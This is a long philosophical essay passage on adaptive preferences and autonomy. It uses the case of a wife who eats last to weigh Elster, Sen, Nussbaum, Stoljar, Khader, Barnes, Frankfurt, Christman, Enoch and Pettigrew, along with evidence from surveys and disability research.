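Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People there had been falsifying their preferences, so nobody knew how many others were ready to act. Jost quotes Kuran's description of Eastern Europeans as "docile, submissive, and even outwardly supportive of the status quo" in a passage about how people begin to justify a new order once change looks inevitable. Kuran's word "outwardly" suggests a different explanation, that many had never believed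 in the old order.

Quiet people may still sincerely support the government. Kuran's tenth person might, and a country full of such people would look just as calm. Quiet is better evidence of consent when dissent is safer and easier. Voting is easy and secret, so a poor person who votes against taxing the rich tells us more about her views than one who doesn't march. A woman living with her in-laws can't object to them in secret, and objecting openly can be hard for her even when no police are involved.

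### Belief and compliance in one person

An interviewer can start by asking the woman in private. If she defends the custom in front of her mother-in-law but rejects it when alone with the interviewer, she was probably only complying. But she may also tell the interviewer what he or she wants to hear. If a visitor from a charity obviously hopes to hear that the custom is unfair, the woman may say so out of politeness or in the hope of getting help. Her answer is stronger evidence if she gives it to people who want opposite answers, so if she defends the custom to both the visitor and her mother-in-law, she probably means it.

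Survey researchers can estimate how many people agree with a statement without learning any individual's answer. They show half of a large group of women three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three statements and one more, such as "A good wife eats last". If the first half agree with 1.8 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, then about 40 per cent agree with the added statement. If 70 per cent agree with it when asked openly, about 30 per cent of the women say they agree without believing it. The method can't identify which women these are, because it hides each woman's answer.

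What she does when nobody is watching may be better evidence of what she believes. Her husband might go away for a month, leaving her alone with plenty of food. If she starts eating well on the first evening, she probably followed the custom for his benefit or his mother's. If she still sets aside the best food for his return, the custom probably matters to her. Neither inference is certain, because people break rules they believe in and keep habits they no longer care about.

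A mother who teaches her daughter that a wife eats after her husband gives weaker evidence of believing in the custom than it seems. She may hate it but teach it because her daughter will marry into a family that punishes wives who don't know it. If she taught it even though her daughter was marrying into a family that all ate together, she would not have that reason, and she would be passing on something she believed in.

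A change in her circumstances can also help show whether she believes in the custom, especially if someone asked her about it beforehand. Suppose she and her husband move to a city, where he says he would be happy for them to eat at the same time. If she had only been complying, she would have little reason to keep waiting and might be relieved. If she believed in the custom, she would be more likely to keep waiting, or to feel uncomfortable when she stopped. Her behaviour soon after the move is better evidence than her behaviour a year or two later, because her new neighbours will have opinions of their own, and by then she may be complying with those.

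She might also change her mind. If people think better of arrangements they can't escape, some may think worse of them once they can. A woman who gives up the custom two years after leaving her in-laws' house may have believed in it sincerely for as long as she had no way out.

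## Adaptive preferences and the test of what is valued

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that arise in a certain way, as when the fox in the fable calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them. A woman who believes in a custom only for as long as she can't escape it resembles the fox, and most philosophers who write about women like her now use Elster's term. Many later writers, though, use it for preferences that are bad for the people who have them, and switching between the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

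### The fox and the composer

Elster (1983) raised the problem in *Sour Grapes* as an objection to utilitarianism, which he took to judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian sharing out the grapes can give the fox none and count no loss, since the fox says he doesn't want any. But the fox stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get any, so it is hard to justify giving him none by pointing to what he wants.

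According to Elster, wanting something out of reach causes a painful tension, which the mind relieves by ceasing to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of this process, which he called sour grapes, as a "blind psychic process operating 'behind the back' of the person". He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone knows her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. A runner with a ruined knee, for example, might take up swimming and work at liking it. Elster thought this was compatible with autonomy. He also observed that people with sour grapes usually disparage what they can't have, often more than necessary, while character planners tend to play up the merits of what they can have, so the runner can come to love swimming without thinking less of running.

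Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that there is a difference but thinks Elster never defined it precisely. Elster calls adaptation "purely causal", but deliberate planning has causes too. He also calls it unconscious, but people don't consciously make themselves hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy. Colburn proposes that the problem is covert influence, where the person necessarily doesn't know the true explanation of their preference. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes are sour if he admitted that he thinks so only because they hang too high. The runner's preference is different because she can fully admit the role her knee played and still enjoy the pool.

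On this proposal, a lot depends on what the woman who eats last could admit to herself. If someone told her that she believes in the custom because her mother-in-law would otherwise have made her life miserable, she might be shaken. Or she might answer that of course she learned it that way, that children learn not to steal by being punished for it, and that she still thinks the custom is right. If she can say that sincerely, her value isn't adaptive in Colburn's sense, however badly it serves her.

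Adaptation is also very common. Enoch describes a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, finds that she isn't talented enough, and becomes a decent philosopher instead. If she always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, her preferences haven't changed, and she has taken the best career left to her. Her preference is adaptive only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

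Enoch finds something slightly irrational in that. Good reasons for wanting something are normally about the thing itself. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would gain by believing it, but the money isn't evidence that it's true. Similarly, the misery of wanting to be a composer gives the teenager a reason to stop wanting it, but doesn't make philosophy the better career. She may still be much happier for having changed, and Enoch thinks adapting is often a very good idea. He adds that it can be an important means of survival for some people living under oppression.

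He also denies that this sort of irrationality makes a preference any less one's own, which seems right. Nobody would tell a contented philosophy professor of fifty that she doesn't really like philosophy because she once hoped to write symphonies. Most people have given up some ambition by that age and stopped missing it, so discounting every adaptive preference would mean discounting much of what adults want.

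### Sen and Nussbaum on getting used to deprivation

In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He wrote about beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could not otherwise bear to go on. A government that measured well-being by pleasure or satisfied desires would overestimate how well off these people are.

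In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Because Indian women fared so badly by other measures, Sen saw no reason to think the widows were really so much healthier, and he thought they had learned to expect very little.

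Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Vasanti, a woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. In Nussbaum's account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vasanti saw the abuse as "painful and bad, but, still, a part of women's lot in life".

This changes Elster's idea considerably. The fox once wanted the grapes, whereas a girl who learns from birth to expect little may never have wanted more. Nussbaum therefore writes of lifelong habituation, in which there is no earlier desire to suppress. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes people whose sense of well-being is higher than their objective circumstances warrant, and treats Elster's sour grapes as only one form of adaptation. Judging what someone's circumstances warrant requires a standard independent of her own satisfaction.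 Nussbaum uses a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health and bodily integrity, that she thinks every government should secure for its citizens, but Sen has always declined to write a fixed list.

Suppose a district can afford one new well. The people of one village have always walked four miles for water and no longer complain about it. The people of another lost their pump last month and are furious. If officials relied on a satisfaction survey, they would dig the well in the second village, and the first would lose out because it had been badly off for so long. Sen and Nussbaum are surely right that this would be unjust.

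But their discounting is modest. It gives less weight to people's satisfaction as a measure of their welfare, or of what others owe them (Jessica Begon has argued for keeping these uses apart). It doesn't imply that anyone's values are not their own. A widow who says she is well may have a low standard of health, or may think that widows shouldn't complain, and a doctor could examine her without judging whether her values are authentic. Vasanti didn't endorse what was happening to her. She called it bad, put up with it, and eventually left.

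### Can a preference be too demeaning to be one's own?

Some feminist philosophers make the bolder claim that the content of a preference can by itself prevent it from being autonomous, a view they call a strong substantive account of autonomy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The usual example is a preference to be someone's slave.

Natalie Stoljar, from whom Enoch took the case of the hungry wife, gave the best-known argument of this kind in 2000. She drew on the sociologist Kristin Luker's California interviews with women who had risked pregnancy by not using contraception and then sought abortions. Some of them felt that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex. They had weighed the pros and cons, so on many theories of autonomy they had decided for themselves. Stoljar thought they had not, because they relied on a false and oppressive idea of how women should behave. *Normative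 Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee 2022) quotes what Stoljar calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous".

Applied to the woman who eats last, the argument runs as follows:

1. The norm that a good wife goes without so that her husband can have plenty is an oppressive norm of femininity.
2. This norm influences her preference for going without.
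3. Preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous.
4. Therefore her preference is not autonomous.

Even if the first two premises are granted, the third is far too broad as it stands. A girl who becomes an engineer because her uncle told her that engineering wasn't for women has a preference that an oppressive norm influenced. Stoljar presumably means women who accept the norm, and whose preferences depend on their accepting it. But it is unclear why accepting a false norm should make a preference someone else's. A slaveholder who thought Black people inferior held a false and oppressive belief, and people readily call it his own and blame him for it. One might answer that the slaveholder's belief served him, while the wife's harms her. That difference is important, but a young man who joins the infantry because he thinks men should be ready to die for their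 country may suffer far more from his norm than she does from hers, and few people would say that his patriotism isn't his.

Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, gives a reason for discounting some desires, whereas Stoljar appeals to an intuition. Philosophers who think rationality consists in satisfying one's desires usually add a test, such as whether the desire would survive if the person were fully informed and of sound mind. Superson points out that a woman's wish to be servile could pass, so she adds a condition inspired by Kant, that an agent who appreciates her own equal worth could rationally adopt the desire. "Deformed desires" fail this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) says that people form such desires in response to unjust social conditions and don't benefit from satisfying them. Its examples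 include a student who wants to go out with her professor because she has learned to look to men for protection and strength.

This argument applies well to the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented. She wears the clothes her husband likes, invites his friends and moves to another city for his career. She forms few interests of her own and considers them less important than his. It is difficult to see how someone who appreciated her equal worth could live like that. The woman who eats last may be like her, or she may be more like an army officer who eats after his troops and thinks no less of himself. Superson's condition counts against her only if her sacrifice depends on a low view of her own worth.

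Even if it does, Superson has shown only that the desire is irrational, and many of people's irrational desires are their own. A man who drives to his ex-wife's street every Sunday to see whether her lights are on is acting irrationally, but nobody else persuaded him to do it.

*Dupes of Patriarchy*, a 2013 paper, argues that neither Stoljar nor Superson is in a position to judge these women. It distinguishes six ways in which a woman's choices can be related to deformed desires. An outsider who sees only what a woman chose can't tell which applies.

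Enoch's objections are more fundamental, because they would apply even if outsiders knew everything. He imagines a woman who goes hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society where no norm or expectation pushes her to do so. Her choice may be sad, but it seems to be her own. He also imagines people using unjust means to replace somebody's bad preference with a good one. If reformers secretly drugged the village wife until she wanted an equal share of the food, no one could object to the content of her new preference, yet it would be less her own than the old one.

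Stoljar can answer the case of the loving wife, because the wife isn't following a norm of femininity. A harder case for Stoljar is a software engineer in Oslo whose parents shared the cooking and taught her that men and women are equals. At thirty-five she joins a strict church, studies its teaching for two years and concludes that a wife should put her husband first, including at meals. She has accepted the same norm as the woman in the village, but she had every alternative available and rejected them all. Stoljar's principle implies that the engineer's preference isn't autonomous, which is hard to believe.

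Many people will want to say that the engineer's value, but not the village woman's, is her own. Since the two women value the same thing, the difference must lie in how they came to value it. Enoch goes on to propose a test of unjust origins, which has difficulties of its own.

### Khader's definition

Serene Khader avoids these problems by dropping the claim that adaptive preferences lack autonomy. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a person's preference as adaptive in the worrying sense if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and probably wouldn't have been formed in better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such preferences are compatible with both autonomy and agency. An aid worker can therefore think that a woman's preference is bad for her without thinking that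 she is confused about what she wants or incapable of running her life. Khader (2020) writes that oppressed people internalize the norms behind their oppression but also negotiate and resist, and that feminists need a conception of autonomy that acknowledges both.

Khader's definition distinguishes eating last from eating less. A custom that has a wife eat last may be unfair even when enough good food is left for her, but it damages her health only when she goes hungry. A nun who grew up in comfort, chose the convent over several other lives and now fasts severely may also be harming herself, but the definition doesn't cover her preference because she didn't form it in bad conditions.

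The last part of the definition assumes that people in decent conditions tend to want what is good for them. This is often true, and unlike Lukács's imputed consciousness, it is open to contrary evidence in a given case. If a woman has money, safety and friends outside the family for ten years and still goes hungry for her husband's sake, there is little reason left to blame her earlier circumstances. But the best evidence only becomes available after somebody has improved her conditions. Until then, whoever applies the definition has to predict what she would want, and Khader proposes safeguards for people who act on such predictions.

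Khader didn't design the definition to determine whether the village woman's value is her own, so it can't justify overriding her choice on the ground that the choice isn't really hers.

Dale Dorsey thinks philosophers could do without the concept of adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), he argues that adaptation explains nothing by itself. The composer and the village wife have both come to prefer what they could get, but only the wife seems to have a problem, so the problem must be something else. It might be her hunger, the injustice of the custom or a mistake about her own needs. The problem can also exist without adaptation. A woman who had wanted since childhood to live on very little, however much food was available, would be just as malnourished.

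Dorsey is mostly right, but adaptation does matter when we treat what people say as evidence, because people who have adapted may say the same thing whatever the facts are. The warehouse packer would think poverty deserved whether or not it was, and the fox would have called the grapes sour however sweet they were. Another example is a widow who would have said she was well in almost any state of health.

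Other philosophers deny that adaptive preferences have to be bad for anyone. Donald Bruckner, who defended them in 2009, defines an adaptive preference as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options", a definition that Enoch takes as his starting point. It covers the composer as well as the wife and leaves open whether either is worse off. Writers may make harm part of the definition, but they must then establish the harm before calling a preference adaptive, rather than infer the harm from the label.

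### Disabled people who value their lives

Many non-disabled people assume that being deaf or paralysed must be a great misfortune. When disabled people say that they like their lives, and sometimes that they wouldn't want a cure, others may reply that they have adapted to their condition. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected to this reply in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and again in *The Minority Body* (2016).

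Suppose a deaf woman says she is glad to be deaf, and a critic replies that she has persuaded herself that hearing doesn't matter because she can't hear. If he only means that she has come to like what she has, the same is true of most people who are happy with their height. If he means that she is content with something bad for her, he first has to show that deafness is bad for her. Her account of her life is some of the best evidence on that question, and he has dismissed it by assuming that deafness is bad for her.

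If people assume that disability makes life worse, they can treat unhappy disabled people as confirmation and dismiss happy ones as having adapted, so no disabled person can ever correct them. A psychiatrist in the 1950s could have dismissed a contented gay man in the same way. Sen and Nussbaum wanted to stop governments from neglecting people who had learned not to complain, but Barnes worries that the concept of adaptive preferences also gives people an excuse for not listening. She believes that physical disability is a way of being different that doesn't by itself make people worse off. One can reject that view and still accept this argument, which is about what the critic is entitled to assume.

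Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named the disagreement in *The disability paradox* (1999). They interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, which is far more than many outsiders would guess, though nearly half did not. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues got a more surprising result in a 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and communicate mainly by moving their eyes. Of the 65 who rated their well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. However, barely half of the people contacted responded, and the most miserable may have been the least inclined to reply.

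A sceptic could say that these people have lowered their standards and now call a life good that they would once have called bad. Jason Riis and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a 2005 study by asking about moods. For a week, 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people used handheld computers to record how they felt when prompted at irregular times. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, although the healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. Participants could answer without deciding what counts as a good life, so lowered standards are a less likely explanation.

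People don't get used to everything, though. Richard Lucas's *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007) used surveys that questioned the same people year after year, including 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled while the surveys were running. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little in the following years. Some of this may come from losing work and income, and the findings don't apply to people disabled from birth.

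Lucas found that people who became disabled reported being less satisfied with their lives than before, and went on doing so for years. At first sight this counts against Barnes, and it is awkward for anyone who thinks that becoming disabled usually makes no difference to happiness. But it is also awkward for critics who attribute disabled people's contentment to sour grapes. If people reliably hid such losses from themselves, those who became disabled would soon report being as satisfied as before. Their answers evidently depend on how their lives are going, which is a reason to believe disabled people who say that theirs are going well.

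Being happy with a disability is also different from preferring to have it. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on people with colostomies, who pass waste into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Patients who needed the bag permanently were happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients who needed it only temporarily, but they would still rather have been without it. Their moods had adapted without changing their preference, so it would be wrong to conclude from their happiness that they had talked themselves into liking the bag. Their happiness also doesn't prove that they had lost nothing.

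Barnes's argument is a problem for Nussbaum's list and, less directly, for Khader's definition. Nussbaum's central capabilities include being able to use the senses. If that means all the senses, a contented deaf woman counts as deprived before anyone has asked her about her life. Khader's idea of basic flourishing is less specific, but someone still has to decide what it includes, and it would be unwise to do that without involving disabled people.

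The village wife might make the same argument, that outsiders have decided in advance that her life is bad and dismiss whatever she says to the contrary. She would have a point about her marriage and what the sacrifice means to her, but her health is different. A blood test can show that she is anaemic, whatever anyone thinks of wives. Anaemia leaves people exhausted and makes childbirth more dangerous, and she would presumably agree that both are bad. A hearing test, by contrast, shows only that the deaf woman can't hear, which she has never denied. If the wife says that she feels perfectly well, her doctor has good reason to doubt it. The doctor could also disagree if she said that she was tired all the time but thought it was worth it, but the blood test would not be evidence against that judgement.

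## Tests of inner harmony, better information and unjust origin

If the tired wife tells her doctor that going hungry is worth it, the doctor may still wonder whether this is her own opinion or one that other people have drilled into her. An obvious way to check is to look for signs of inner conflict. For example, she might briefly resent her husband for taking a third helping, and then wish she hadn't felt that way.

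### A will at peace with itself

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory on this idea in 1971. People have desires for things, such as a cigarette, and desires about their desires, such as a wish not to crave cigarettes. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own when she wholeheartedly identifies with it at the higher level. The reluctant smoker's craving fails this test, as do the fantasies that shame Bartky's activist P.

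The hungry wife passes the test of inner harmony if she wants to go without food, is glad that she wants to, and has no wish to be different. But her attitudes toward her desires may have adapted along with the desires themselves. Pettigrew shows how this could happen with a gay man in a deeply religious community. He comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men aren't open to him. The community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone who prefers women. His higher-order preferences adapt in the same way, until none of them conflicts with the others.

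In what Enoch calls deep oppression cases, oppression has shaped a person's values at every level, so no inner conflict remains. He thinks such cases refute Frankfurt's account. On that account, the wife's preference for going without would count as less than fully hers while she still resented the third helping, but as entirely hers once her in-laws had trained the resentment out of her. She would therefore become more autonomous as her oppression became more thorough, whereas Enoch thinks she would become less autonomous.

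The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection, in which a hypnotist gives someone a new desire along with everything Frankfurt requires for it to be her own. Her will is then free of inner conflict, but hardly anyone would say that she had made up her own mind.

### Accepting one's own history

In John Christman's theory, whether a desire is authentic depends on the person's attitude toward how she acquired it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1991 version counts a desire as authentic if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. In his 2009 version, a desire is authentic if she would not be alienated from it if she reflected critically on how it developed. Being alienated from a desire, in Christman's sense, means judging it negatively or reacting to it with negative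 feelings.

The later version suits the wife better, since a girl of six can't do much to resist her mother's training. Its result also depends on more than what she says. She would fail the test if she felt disgusted with her own obedience whenever she remembered her grandmother slapping her for taking an egg, even if she insisted that the custom was right.

However, a wholehearted wife would pass this test. She may remember the slap and think it did her good. Paul Benson raised this problem with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and her body. Benson argued that the norms of beauty are so deeply ingrained in her that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them.

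Marilyn Friedman thinks a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage is acting autonomously if those beliefs reflect what she really cares about. In Friedman's view, she is still less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Friedman adds that people's choices under coercive conditions are a less reliable guide to what they care about. That is a good reason to question the wife carefully, but it doesn't show that her sincere answer fails to reflect her own values.

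### Do deep oppression cases refute these tests?

A defender of Frankfurt or Christman could say that the fault lies in the wife's circumstances, not in her will. Her relatives have taught her to expect less than her share and would punish her for taking more, which can be true even if her values are her own. If a man has cheerfully worked for half pay all his life, his employer still owes him the other half. Christman says that oppression is compatible with autonomy.

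Enoch gives a bleaker version of this reply in a footnote. If nothing in the wife objects to her hunger, there is no self left that could object, so her choice is as autonomous as any other. He calls this "oppression's absolute victory" and would accept it only if he could find no alternative, though a depressing conclusion may still be true. Enoch also agrees that the fault is in the wife's situation and not in her, so he denies that calling her choice nonautonomous insults her. He and Christman disagree about whether bad circumstances can not only wrong her but also make a value less her own.

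Philosophers' intuitions don't settle this. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, describes their conflicting reactions to a woman who believes, after reflection, that wives should be submissive. Some conclude that traditional lives can be autonomous, and others that any theory that implies this must be wrong. The first group has no reason to find cases of deep oppression troubling.

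The hypnotist example is better evidence against Frankfurt, because almost nobody thinks hypnosis leaves people to decide for themselves. But growing up in a village is not much like hypnosis. The girl spends years among people who give her reasons for the custom, good or bad, and some girls remain unconvinced.

### What she would want if she knew more

Another test is what the wife would choose, whatever she thinks now, if she had full information, reasoned well and vividly imagined the consequences. This test is appealing because it corrects mistakes without requiring anyone else to decide what is good for her. It works well for a pregnant woman who avoids nourishing food because of false beliefs about it.

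The philosopher Susan Babbitt objected that information doesn't help someone whose sense of self leaves no room for her own flourishing. Suppose someone shows Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife in convincing detail how much happier she would be if she refused to move for her husband's career. She could believe all of it and still move, because she has never thought of her own happiness as a reason to do anything.

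The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Babbitt's conclusion that "habitual servility" defines this woman's sense of self, and that the idea of autonomy doesn't apply to a self like hers. This resembles the bleak defence of Frankfurt, in which no self is left to object, but Babbitt draws the opposite conclusion about autonomy. Both views seem exaggerated, because a woman who can organize a household move and find her way around a new city has a self, even if she thinks she deserves little.

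Babbitt is right about people who give their own good no weight at all, but the wife in the doctor's surgery isn't one of them. When she says that being tired is worth it, she is counting her tiredness as a drawback. She may give it too little weight, but a nurse in an epidemic or the father of a sick child may do the same, and no amount of information would establish how much weight they ought to give it.

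Babbitt thought that some people need facts less than they need experiences that change them. Diana Meyers, who thinks that oppression can damage the skills of introspection and imagination, describes education programmes about female genital cutting that work partly through such experiences. One invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture.

Such exercises may well help a woman take seriously a possibility she had never considered. But experience can change people in different directions. Two years in a Mumbai office might persuade the hungry wife that she is her husband's equal, while the same time in a convent might persuade her that sacrifice is the purpose of life. Anyone who wants to know what she would value "if she knew more" has to decide which of these experiences counts as knowing more.

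### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch looks instead at what caused the preference. He first distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has sovereignty over something if she has the last word on it. She has nonalienation if her own values or deep commitments determine what happens. The two usually go together, but not always. If a man has resolved to stop drinking and his wife pours his whisky down the sink, he loses some sovereignty, but his life fits his commitments better.

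If nobody would stop the hungry wife from taking more food, she has the last word on what she eats. Enoch therefore thinks that her preference, however she came by it, doesn't reduce her sovereignty, but that refusing to take it seriously might. He sees the problem as one of nonalienation, because she lives by her deep commitments but he doubts that they are fully hers. In a deep oppression case she wouldn't feel alienated from them, and Enoch doesn't claim that she does.

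According to Enoch's criterion, a preference has an autonomy deficit if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights or entitlements shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox in the fable doesn't have this problem, because nobody wronged him by letting the vine grow high. But suppose the grapes had belonged to him and someone had moved them out of reach for his own purposes. The fox's new indifference to grapes would then be less his own. Enoch thinks that someone who acts on such a preference is like a pawn in another person's game.

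The unjust origin test explains some of the cases that are hard to handle by judging preferences by their content. The software engineer in Oslo came to believe that she should put her husband first, and no one wronged her in the process, so her view can be fully her own. Slavery didn't violate the slaveholder's rights, so he can't use the test to disown his racism.

The case of JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf, is less straightforward. His father, a sadistic tyrant, raises JoJo to share his values. The father arguably wronged JoJo by doing so, in which case JoJo's cruelty is not fully his own. Wolf concludes that JoJo isn't morally responsible for what he does, but Enoch treats responsibility as a separate question, so on his account we might still blame JoJo.

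### The kidnapped pianist

Much depends on the phrase "in the appropriate way". Suppose someone kidnaps a man and keeps him for years in a room with little but a piano. The man comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. Enoch thinks this love is fully the man's own, even though he would not have it without the kidnapping. He explains that the injustice must not be incidental, and that the way the preference forms has to be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances. The pianist would presumably have grown just as fond of the piano if a long quarantine had kept him indoors. Enoch admits that he hasn't made the condition fully clear, and relies on people often being able to recognize a deviant causal chain.

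Taken literally, the condition excludes too much. The fox would have lost interest in his grapes just as quickly if a storm had carried them off. Enoch considers a man who has learned through hardship to settle for very little. He says the man's preference is nonautonomous if the hardship was unjust, but may have no deficit if the hardship wasn't unjust and the man is at peace with it. But hunger presumably lowers people's hopes in much the same way whether a drought or a landlord causes it. If the fox and the poor man have autonomy deficits, Enoch needs another reason to say that the pianist doesn't. One may be that the pianist spent years finding out what playing was like, whereas the fox found out nothing about the grapes.

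Enoch's criterion also implies that if drought lowers one man's hopes and a greedy landlord lowers another's, only the first man's hopes are fully his own, even if the two men think and feel exactly the same. This makes sense if autonomy is mainly freedom from other people's control. But Enoch usually describes autonomy as being the author of one's life, and the implication makes less sense on that account because neither man chose to want so little.

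### Degrees of autonomy and later endorsement

For Enoch, an autonomy deficit is greater when the injustice was more serious, or when it did more than other causes to shape the preference. A wife whose in-laws starved her into accepting the custom has a larger deficit than one who put up with a few unkind remarks. If a wife would have come to accept the custom anyway, for example through religious study, her preference may be autonomous. These degrees matter because, on a demanding theory of justice, nearly everyone has grown up amid some injustice. Enoch accepts that many people's preferences may then be less than fully autonomous, but he calls this a worry about politics, not about his theory.

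People can also make such a preference their own later. Pettigrew gives the example of a lesbian in Britain in 2012 who comes to prefer staying unmarried because she can't marry the woman she loves. Her preference has a deficit by Enoch's criterion. Suppose that when the law changes two years later, she remembers why she stopped wanting to marry, thinks it over and still doesn't want to. Enoch suggests that a person may make a preference autonomous by understanding how injustice produced it and then endorsing it, provided the motives behind her endorsement don't have a similar deficit.

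The hungry wife would find it hard to meet this last condition in her village, because the pride and piety that lead her to endorse the custom come from the same upbringing. She would have a better chance after ten years in a city, with her own income and friends who disagree with her. Enoch's condition is close to Christman's test of reflection on one's own history, but it adds a requirement about the origins of the reflection itself. Enoch doesn't say how far back this requirement goes. If every motive behind every endorsement had to be free of injustice, hardly anyone could make a preference her own.

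### Terlazzo's test of the options

In *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, a thesis at the Australian National University, Rosa Terlazzo counts a preference as autonomous only if the person was exposed to live and valuable alternatives while developing it. A live alternative is, roughly, one that she could seriously imagine choosing. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), Terlazzo stresses that these requirements apply to the options a person has, not to the one she prefers. A woman who thinks her husband should make all the family's decisions may therefore be autonomous, provided that she was exposed to such alternatives while forming that view.

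Terlazzo and Enoch would probably agree about the village wife and the engineer in Oslo, but not about everyone. A shepherd's son might grow up on a remote island where everybody keeps sheep and people treat one another fairly. He fails Terlazzo's test because he has had no live alternatives, but no injustice has shaped his love of the life. A young surgeon in Boston might come to prefer general practice because her seniors humiliate her. She could pass Terlazzo's test because she had many good alternatives, including hospitals with kinder staff, but her preference has a deficit by Enoch's criterion.

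Each seems right about one of these cases. Enoch can accept this, because he presents injustice as only one source of autonomy deficits and agrees that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. Terlazzo's test is also easier to apply. An outsider can find out whether a girl had ever met a wife who ate with her husband more easily than whether injustice caused the girl's opinions. But someone still has to decide which alternatives are valuable, and the villagers may not agree.

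Terlazzo wants to respect the preferences adults have already formed, including adaptive ones, while preventing children from forming adaptive preferences. For example, showing an eight-year-old girl how other families live doesn't require anyone to discount her mother's beliefs.

### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew agrees with Enoch that the origin of a preference matters more than its content. He cites Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, a woman so unselfish that she took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. Pettigrew thinks that if a man in a fairly equal society had become like this through reflection, we might find him strange but almost admirable. But Pettigrew doubts that an unjust origin always makes a preference less autonomous.

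One of Pettigrew's counterexamples is a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his problems by himself. He can't stop the street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time the shared work becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now prefer to defeat homophobia with his allies even if he could do it alone. Oppression directly shaped this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

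Enoch could compare him to the pianist. Homophobia brought him to the group, but he discovered for himself what it was like to work with other people. The comparison isn't perfect, since the group exists to fight the homophobia, whereas the piano had nothing to do with the kidnapping. A better answer is that the man has made the preference his own. He knows exactly why he joined, and has probably thought more about the injustice than most people. Some philosophers wouldn't share Pettigrew's hesitation anyway. Khader notes that some philosophers see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others see the same person as a central example of diminished autonomy.

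Pettigrew also imagines a society that never criticizes or restrains boys, because it thinks them innately wise, but brings up girls much as sensible modern parents bring up any child. The men turn out selfish and the women decent. The women owe their values to an unjust system, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that they lack any autonomy. Enoch can deal with this case more easily. A mother who vaccinates only her daughters because she thinks girls are feeble insults them, but she does not wrong them by giving them the vaccine. Similarly, the girls in Pettigrew's society were given, for a bad reason, the moral education that every child should have. That education shaped their values, and the insult may have contributed little to those values.

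Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's account may be circular. Suppose that in some society the roles open to women involve caring for others, while the roles open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, so both get what they want. Whether this society is unjust depends partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way. If they aren't, the society satisfies everyone's reasonable preferences, and it would be odd to call it oppressive. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter, not just that we couldn't find out.

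Enoch partly anticipated this. He says that the injustice must not be the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, so he has to find another injustice. An obvious candidate is that women can't take up the men's roles. Closing a profession to women is unfair even if no woman wants to enter it. A philosopher who thinks that injustice consists only of frustrated preferences can't say this and still argues in a circle, but Enoch doesn't have to hold that view. The injustice is easier to identify in the hungry wife's village, because relatives who would punish her for eating enough are wronging her whatever she prefers.

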